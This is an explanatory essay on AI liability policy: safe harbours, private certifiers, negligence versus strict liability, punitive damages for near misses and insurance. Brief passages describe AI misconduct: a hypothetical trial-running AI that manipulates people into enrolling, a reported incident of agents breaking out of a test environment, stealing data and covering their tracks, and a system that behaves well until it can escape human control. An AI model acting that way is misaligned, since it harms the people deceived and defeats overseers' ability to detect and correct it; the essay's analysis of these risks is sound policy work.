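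Under this bill, the professional would stay liable. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that disclosure would let professionals make informed decisions about which tools to use. That could work, since Galasso and Luo found that doctors who fear lawsuits increase demand for new medical devices. But a list of known limitations leaves out those the developer never looked for. The 30-day rule also requires the developer to disclose a serious failure but not to fix it. A doctor who relied on the system could then take the blame for a fault only the developer could have corrected. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

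### How California's bill lost its shield

California's SB 813 began with much stronger protection. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. To win a suit over injury or property damage caused by a certified model, a plaintiff would have had to prove intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't hold either the company or the developer liable. The committee warned that businesses would have a reason not to examine certified models, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. It also predicted a "check-the-box" approach, in which developers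 did only what the certificate required.

The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a group that hoped to become one of the certifiers. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill, and so did the technology industry it would have protected. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and that the certifiers would not include people from the industry. Developers may therefore value a say in the standard as much as protection from lawsuits.

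The committee first weakened the immunity to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The final law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, is weaker still. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, in the text reproduced by GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This is close to the ordinary American rule on compliance with regulations, and the consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence. Before the signing, the state senate approved the final version with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

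The state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organisation". No developer has to hire one. The law can't do much to freeze design, because a jury can always decide that a developer should have done more than the audit required. But it gives developers little reason to ask for an audit, especially since a plaintiff can use an unfavourable one against them.

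### Rewarding developers that find their own mistakes

Texas and Colorado wrote different defences into their AI laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) bans, among other things, developing AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. A company has a defence if it discovered its own violation through testing, feedback from others, or an internal review, but the review counts only if the company substantially follows the latest AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar one. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its defence required the company to find and fix the violation, and to follow NIST's framework or an equivalent.

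Only the state attorney general can sue under either law, so these defences wouldn't have helped Character Technologies against Megan Garcia. The defences do suggest an answer to Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage testing. A legislature could, for example, rule out punitive damages against a developer that discovered a danger through its own tests and promptly fixed it. Citing the latest version of an outside framework also lets the standard change without a new statute. But NIST's framework describes how to manage risk and doesn't set a limit on how often a model may fail.

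Congress may override some state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require licensed private verifiers to assess whether the largest developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks. BillTrack50 reports that the bill would displace state laws imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. An earlier draft proposed three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925*). Even without a safe harbour, a developer that passed an assessment by a federally licensed verifier would cite the result to a jury in its defence.

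### Ball's market for private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a safe harbour. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom. The original SB 813 closely resembled his plan but offered broader protection.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission of government experts and appointed outsiders. The commission would license several private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its member developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that joined and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models.

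Under the plan, for example, victims couldn't sue a certified developer if a fraudster used its model to rob thousands of people, but they could if the model escaped from an internal test and robbed them. The developer would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The plan would probably block a suit like the one over the Florida State University shooting. Its effect on a suit like Garcia's, where the user was the victim, is less clear, because a developer might argue that a teenager who got around its safeguards had misused the product.

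Ball wants several certifiers because he thinks a single regulator would let its rules become steadily more complex and would be slow to adopt new technology. In his view, competition would keep the standard from freezing, because certifiers could try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers continuously. One certifier could also specialise in open-weight models. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for a similar reason, saying it doesn't fix a single testing method in law.

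### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Competition among certifiers could also lower the standard. The Senate committee objected that certifiers would relax their requirements to attract customers. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would avoid a certifier known for leniency because they could lose their own protection after another customer's disaster.

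Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $20 million a year in precautions and delays, and losing protection would cost it $200 million in expected liability. The developer would do better with the lenient certifier unless that choice raised its yearly chance of losing protection by more than 10 percentage points.

The threat of revocation seems unlikely to keep certifiers strict. The commission would usually revoke a licence only after something had gone badly wrong and investigators had traced it to the certifier's negligence. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. If three of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure not to do it.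 Developers might therefore be safer with a lenient certifier that many others use than with one that few use. Developers that lost their protection could also apply to another certifier.

Ball's better argument is about reputation. Large companies that buy AI systems may prefer a developer with a respected certificate, which would give careful developers a commercial reason to choose a strict certifier. This incentive works for dangers that customers care about, but it is less reliable when the victims are strangers, whose lawsuits are the main ones Ball's plan would block.

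Changing who pays the certifier could weaken its incentive to please developers. California's law lets an auditor take money from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The commission could also assign certifiers to developers at random, which would remove the incentive to please them but also most of the competition that Ball wants.

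### Are juries worse at setting standards?

Ball accepts that private certifiers could fail, but he thinks leaving the standards to courts is worse. Without a safe harbour, he argues, judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI will write the first real standards, and what those standards cover will depend on which accidents reach court. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a precedent. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved, which is not always the one most at fault. He fears one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

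Much of this is fair, as the conflicting table-saw verdicts show. But a jury's mistake mostly affects one case, and the next jury can hear better evidence. A certifier that overlooks a danger makes the same mistake for every developer it certifies, and the safe harbour blocks the lawsuits that might have exposed the danger.

Some cases could still reach a jury under the plan. A victim's lawyer would allege gross negligence, and if the judge let the claim proceed, the developer would face discovery and perhaps a trial. The developer would have a better chance of winning, but much of the uncertainty that worries Ball would remain.

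Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster made a call, and Ball thinks that holding AI developers responsible for everything people do with their models would destroy the industry. But a model, unlike a phone company, can write the fraudster's script, choose the victims and make the calls. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day and says that developers could stop many such crimes more efficiently than the police could. That is a reason to keep some pressure on developers, though Ball wants it to come from certifiers instead of courts.

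His plan does less for victims. He notes that the federal vaccine programme passes on an estimated 85 percent of damages to victims, a much larger share than tort suits do, but he proposes no equivalent fund. Someone injured with the help of a certified model could sue only the person who misused it, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

### Could professional custom do the job?

Courts could also let AI developers set their own standard by treating them as professionals and judging them by customary care, as they judge doctors. The law professor Bryan Choi examines this idea in *AI Malpractice* (2024). He thinks the customary standard suits work that society can't do without, that carries serious risks, and in which experts disagree too much for a court to define one correct method. Under this standard, professionals can use a range of methods but are still liable for incompetence.

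Choi doubts that AI development meets these conditions yet. He argues that society doesn't depend on the field the way it depends on medicine, and that experts may come to agree on methods more in deep learning than they have in conventional programming. For now he prefers strict liability, and his argument mainly describes when developers might deserve protection.

AI developers also lack a settled custom. Leading developers commonly test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, but they disagree about how much access to give outside evaluators and when to call the police. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, four industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. A court looking for customary care would find many common practices but little agreement on how well a developer must carry them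 out. California already requires large developers to publish how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which may help a custom form sooner.

The bigger difficulty is the small number of companies. One doctor can't change what hundreds of thousands of others do, so custom holds each doctor to a standard set by others. If five companies build the most advanced models and three skip a precaution, those three can say that most of the industry does the same. They also have a reason to discourage each other from adopting it, as the saw makers may have done with the brake. Even among doctors, Frakes found no measurable benefit to patients from a change in the custom that courts applied.

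Ball's plan has a milder version of the same problem. He expects the leading developers' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, and certifiers would probably have to draw much of their expertise from those companies. He suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares and limiting how many of them come from the industry. That would reduce financial conflicts of interest, but former employees may still regard their old employer's methods as normal.

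### What would stop a safe harbour from freezing design?

Illinois's bill and the RISE Act mostly reward developers for paperwork rather than results. For chatbots, a certifier could instead test each model on conversations its developer hadn't seen and set a maximum rate of dangerous answers. Developers could then choose any design that met the limit. The tests would also have to count harmful refusals, or the easiest way to pass would be to answer fewer questions. Ball suggests that legislators could eventually judge certifiers by the number of incidents that injure people or damage property. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon may cause no incidents until it causes a catastrophe, so for the harms that Illinois's bill covers, regulators have to rely more on indirect tests and written procedures.

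Expiry dates are harder to set for software than for a machine. A developer might delay safety fixes until the next audit if every update ended the protection, but a certificate that survived every update could cover a model very different from the one the certifier tested. The original SB 813 let each certifier decide which updates required a new certificate. A sensible rule might let developers strengthen safeguards without a new review but require one when they loosen a safeguard or give the model new capabilities. Ball would avoid part of the problem by certifying the company instead of each model, although AI can still change a lot in the year between audits.

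Developers also need a reason to act on what they learn between audits. In an invented example, a developer discovers a month after certification that its system has a danger that will cause $50 million of harm over the remaining 11 months. Fixing it immediately would cost $10 million and prevent all the harm. Without a safe harbour, the developer would expect to pay for 40 percent of the harm, or $20 million. A presumption in its favour would reduce this to 15 percent, or $7.5 million.

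| Protection | Expected liability if the developer does nothing | Cheaper to fix the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | Yes |
| Presumption of due care | $7.5 million | No |
| Full protection until the next audit | $0 | No |
| Full protection that ends a month after the developer learns of the danger | About $18 million | Yes |

The last rule preserves most of the incentive to fix known dangers, but it gives the developer a reason not to look for new ones. The rule would work only if the developer had to keep testing, preferably with outsiders who could report what they found.

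Stronger protection attracts more developers but gives them less reason to act on a danger afterwards. A legislature could vary the protection with the size of the harm. Ball suggests, as one option, giving full protection only below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. Illinois's bill does the opposite, leaving developers liable for smaller harms and protecting careless ones only when the damage is enormous.

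## Would strict liability produce better designs than a test of design?

A safe harbour protects a developer that meets a standard set by someone else. Strict liability could remove both the protection and the standard. Even under strict liability, the plaintiff in a product case has to prove a defect, so a jury deciding a claim over a saw compares designs much as it would in a negligence case. But courts apply a stricter version to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where the company has to pay if flying rubble injures a neighbour, however careful it was.

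The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the most advanced AI systems the same way. Under negligence law, he says, a developer that runs the standard tests will probably escape liability when someone gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The standard precautions therefore help the developer in court as well as preventing harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm regardless of its precautions, it would gain nothing by looking careful. In the earlier two-design example, the familiar design would cost it $100 million and the new one $60 million, so it would have no legal reason to wait for a rival to adopt the new design first.

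Strict liability could also encourage precautions that no court would think to require. Suppose a developer could prevent $50 million of harm by delaying a release for three months, at a cost of $30 million. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that a reasonable company would have waited. If the developer would be held liable only 10 percent of the time, the delay would save it $5 million on average, which is less than the delay costs, so it releases the model on schedule. Under strict liability the delay would save it the full $50 million, so it waits. Weil reasons that developers know more about their models than any regulator or jury, and will use that knowledge if they have to pay for the harm.

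Even under strict liability, a plaintiff would have to prove that the model caused the injury, so a developer could reduce its liability by making harm harder to trace or by training its model to refuse requests.

### Can releasing a model be careless?

Weil's second argument is that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. In a 2026 paper quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil adds that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases, a plaintiff could not point to a precaution the developer should have taken.

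Ramakrishnan replies that the release can itself be the careless act. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, one judge wrote that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't play there without substantial risk. Courts ignore some choices that increase risk, such as a truck driver's scenic detour, because society tolerates them. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would be as tolerant of a company that released a dangerous AI system.

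He is probably right about extreme cases. A jury can decide that nobody should have released a model that urges children to kill themselves. It is much less able to judge whether a developer should have waited three months or left out one capability. Weil's rule helps most in these less obvious cases, because the developer, rather than a jury, compares the alternatives.

### Making developers pay for near misses

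Strict liability fails if the harm is so large that the developer can't pay for it. Once a disaster would bankrupt the company, a worse disaster would cost it nothing more. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would also charge the responsible company for the risk that a system willing to deceive people might have caused a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 looks like a real near miss. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks.

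The right amount of extra damages depends on how often near misses happen. If a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one, an extra $200 million per near miss would cover the expected harm. If there are only ten, developers would have to pay an extra $20 billion for each, which many couldn't do. Weil accepts that his proposal would work poorly if near misses were rare, and suggests that the government might then have to approve models before release.

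Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Even if they could estimate it, an extra $200 million in punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation in a case with $1 million of losses. The Supreme Court rarely accepts a ratio of ten or more, although it has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm.

The proposal could also lead to the wrong design. A developer can reduce near misses by making its models safer, or by training away the visible misbehaviour without removing the cause. Weil himself warns that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would produce few near misses, so its developer would pay little in punitive damages even though the system might be the most dangerous.

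### Which proposals are really strict?

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* comes closest to Weil's rule. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published this model bill in July 2026 for legislators to adopt. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving modified copies.

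The thresholds resemble those in Illinois's SB 3444, but above them the Illinois bill would protect a careless developer, while the model bill would hold even a careful one liable. The institute would count harm over any 12-month period as well as harm from a single event. If courts added up unrelated deaths, 100 suicides linked to one chatbot in a year could count as a catastrophe. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, that might be a more immediate concern than a biological weapon.

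The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so a developer could avoid it by using slightly fewer. This would improve safety if the smaller model were less dangerous, but not if better training methods made it just as capable.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would mostly not impose strict liability. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. A plaintiff challenging a design would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", that a reasonable alternative design existed. Complying with safety regulations would be evidence in the developer's favour but not a complete defence.

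A separate part of the bill makes a developer "strictly liable" even if it "exercised all possible care", but the plaintiff must still prove that the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". That wording closely follows the American Law Institute's 1965 rule, and the bill doesn't explain how a court should identify the defect. The bill requires proof of an alternative design only for the negligence claim, so a plaintiff might avoid that requirement by bringing the strict liability claim. But a court might compare designs anyway, as many courts did under the 1965 rule. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

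The bill does address one of Ramakrishnan's complaints about product liability. It defines "design" to include the choice of training data, testing, and unexpected skills that appear in the finished system. A plaintiff could therefore criticise how the developer built and tested a model without presenting the problem as a flaw in the finished product.

The attacks by AI agents led to more proposals in the autumn of 2026. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before, Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had announced a bill that would cover only "reckless" design. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he soon introduced it with Senator Chris Murphy and that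 it would create civil and criminal liability for hacking. The bill's test is a form of negligence because, according to 葉, a developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

Ohm also told the senators that existing hacking laws may not work well against AI developers, because prosecutors often have to prove that someone intended the crime. Hawley and Murphy's bill would fill that gap. But under a "reasonable safeguards" standard, a developer could still defend itself by showing that it had copied other companies' safeguards.

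Other senators were negotiating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This is a negligence standard that a regulator would apply before anyone was hurt. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If those state laws included the right to sue, injured people could have less protection than they do now.

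Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles to suits by third parties against developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That might help people such as Suzanne Adams's family, since Adams was not the person using ChatGPT. But making it easier to sue would not by itself make developers pay regardless of fault.

### What if other people get the benefits?

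Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its models cause, even though the developer earns only part of the value they create. Ramakrishnan argues that this would discourage valuable releases, especially of general-purpose models, whose benefits reach many people who never pay the developer.

He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft would discourage it from letting its models teach programming at all. Another model might suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If the developer had to pay whenever a patient died after such a mistake, it might withdraw a tool that saves many more people than it harms.

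The same problem affects small decisions about how a model behaves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot answers a million questions a year about safe doses of a common painkiller. The answers prevent 50 accidental deaths, but five people use them to plan fatal overdoses. If a court values each death at $5 million, strict liability would cost the developer $25 million. If the answers earn the developer $2 million, refusing to give them would save it $23 million but lead to 45 more deaths. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if the jury agreed that answering was reasonable. A jury may also overlook the people the answers saved, but negligence at least lets the developer raise them in its defense.

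Weil answers that if an AI system does more good than harm, its developer and customers should be willing to bear the cost of the harm, partly through higher prices. This argument holds for a diagnostic tool that a hospital pays for, but it is weaker when a chatbot is free or competition keeps the price far below what the answers are worth.

Weil also suggests that governments could subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the model does. Even with a $1 billion grant, the developer in the painkiller example would still save $23 million by refusing to answer. The government would have to pay developers for the answers their models give. To do that, it would have to work out how many deaths each kind of answer prevents, and no agency is likely to manage that for every subject people ask about.

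A narrower rule might apply strict liability only to "abnormally dangerous" capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan says courts would probably resist this, because they have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. Courts also hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it becomes common, and powerful models may soon be common. A legislature could overrule the courts on both points, but would still have to decide which capabilities to include. A model's ability to attack a power grid by itself seems an obvious one, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because it also helps the software's owners fix them.

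The model bill avoids this difficulty because it depends on how much harm occurred rather than on what an AI model can do. That also makes it less likely to lead developers to stop chatbots from answering everyday questions, unless courts add up many small harms. Even so, the bill could discourage a developer from publishing an AI model that would help many companies defend their systems but might also help one attacker cause a disaster.

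### When the harm is bigger than the company

Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The company can reduce that chance by choosing one of three safety regimes. The table adds the expected loss to each regime's price, which is assumed to be its total cost. The developer can lose at most $5 billion, while society can lose $200 billion.

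| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but the developer would choose the basic one. Moving from basic to advanced would cost the developer $40 million and reduce its expected loss by only $25 million.

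Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give this developer a significant incentive to choose one of the stronger regimes, because the extra care could save it from liability. This is true of the advanced regime if courts clearly require it. The developer could then pay $50 million to comply and owe no damages, instead of the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic regime.

If courts required the comprehensive regime, complying would cost the developer $200 million, while ignoring the standard and choosing the basic regime would still cost only $60 million, so the developer would rather be negligent. Requiring the comprehensive regime would therefore produce less safety than requiring the advanced one. A vaguer standard wouldn't help either, because even a complete escape from liability is worth at most $60 million to this company.

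The comparison also depends on how much the company owns. With more than $8 billion in assets, it would choose the advanced regime under strict liability too. It would choose the comprehensive regime if it had more than $30 billion under a clear negligence standard, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Google owns much more than that, so in this example either rule would give it the right incentive. The objection applies more to smaller developers, and to disasters that even Google couldn't pay for. A large company might also put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay.

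Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a developer's lawyers more influence. A general counsel can tell the chief executive that better testing might save the company in court, which wouldn't be true under strict liability. This could be an advantage when the harm would bankrupt the company. But it also gives the lawyers a reason to recommend whichever tests look best in court. Weil's rule would remove both the advantage and this incentive.

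### Would insurers do better than juries?

Weil expects the law to require developers to carry liability insurance, which could make up for their limited assets even without covering the whole disaster. Suppose the company in the last example had to buy $35 billion of cover in addition to its $5 billion in assets, and the premium exactly matched the risk. Its total expected cost would be $410 million with the basic regime, $250 million with the advanced one and $240 million with the comprehensive one. The company would then choose the comprehensive regime, which is best for society.

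This works only if the insurer can tell the three regimes apart. If it charged the same premium for all of them, the developer would have only its own $5 billion at stake and would go back to the basic one. Weil accepts that insurers and regulators need better ways to measure the risks of AI models before they can set premiums or decide how much cover to require. Ramakrishnan also thinks the range of possible misuse makes general-purpose models hard to insure.

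Insurers could learn fairly quickly which precautions prevent common, minor harms, such as unwanted purchases by an agent. They see claims from many customers, and they lose money if they reward a precaution that doesn't work. A jury usually sees one injury and never finds out whether its decision made anyone safer. Even for minor harms, though, last year's claims may be of little use in predicting the harms this year's model will cause.

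An insurer would have no past claims for catastrophes to rely on, so it would have to use tests, outside evaluators and questions about the developer's procedures. If it gave a discount for a written safety plan or a familiar filter, developers would adopt those whether or not they reduced the risk. The insurer would have more reason than a certifier to check that these measures worked, because it would have to pay for the disaster. But if the disaster would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, the insurer would lose little more from even greater harm.

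Insurers are already wary of AI, partly because a single flaw in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to make claims at once. They can't spread that risk as they can spread the risk of house fires in different cities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An exclusion puts the risk back on the insured company, which may then take more care or, if it has few assets, go without cover.

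Some insurers do offer cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays businesses if an AI tool performs worse than the insurers expected when they assessed it. That standard is clear, but a tool that was dangerous from the start can meet it by continuing to perform as expected. An insurer worried about changes in performance may also prefer a model that stays the same, even when an update would make it safer.
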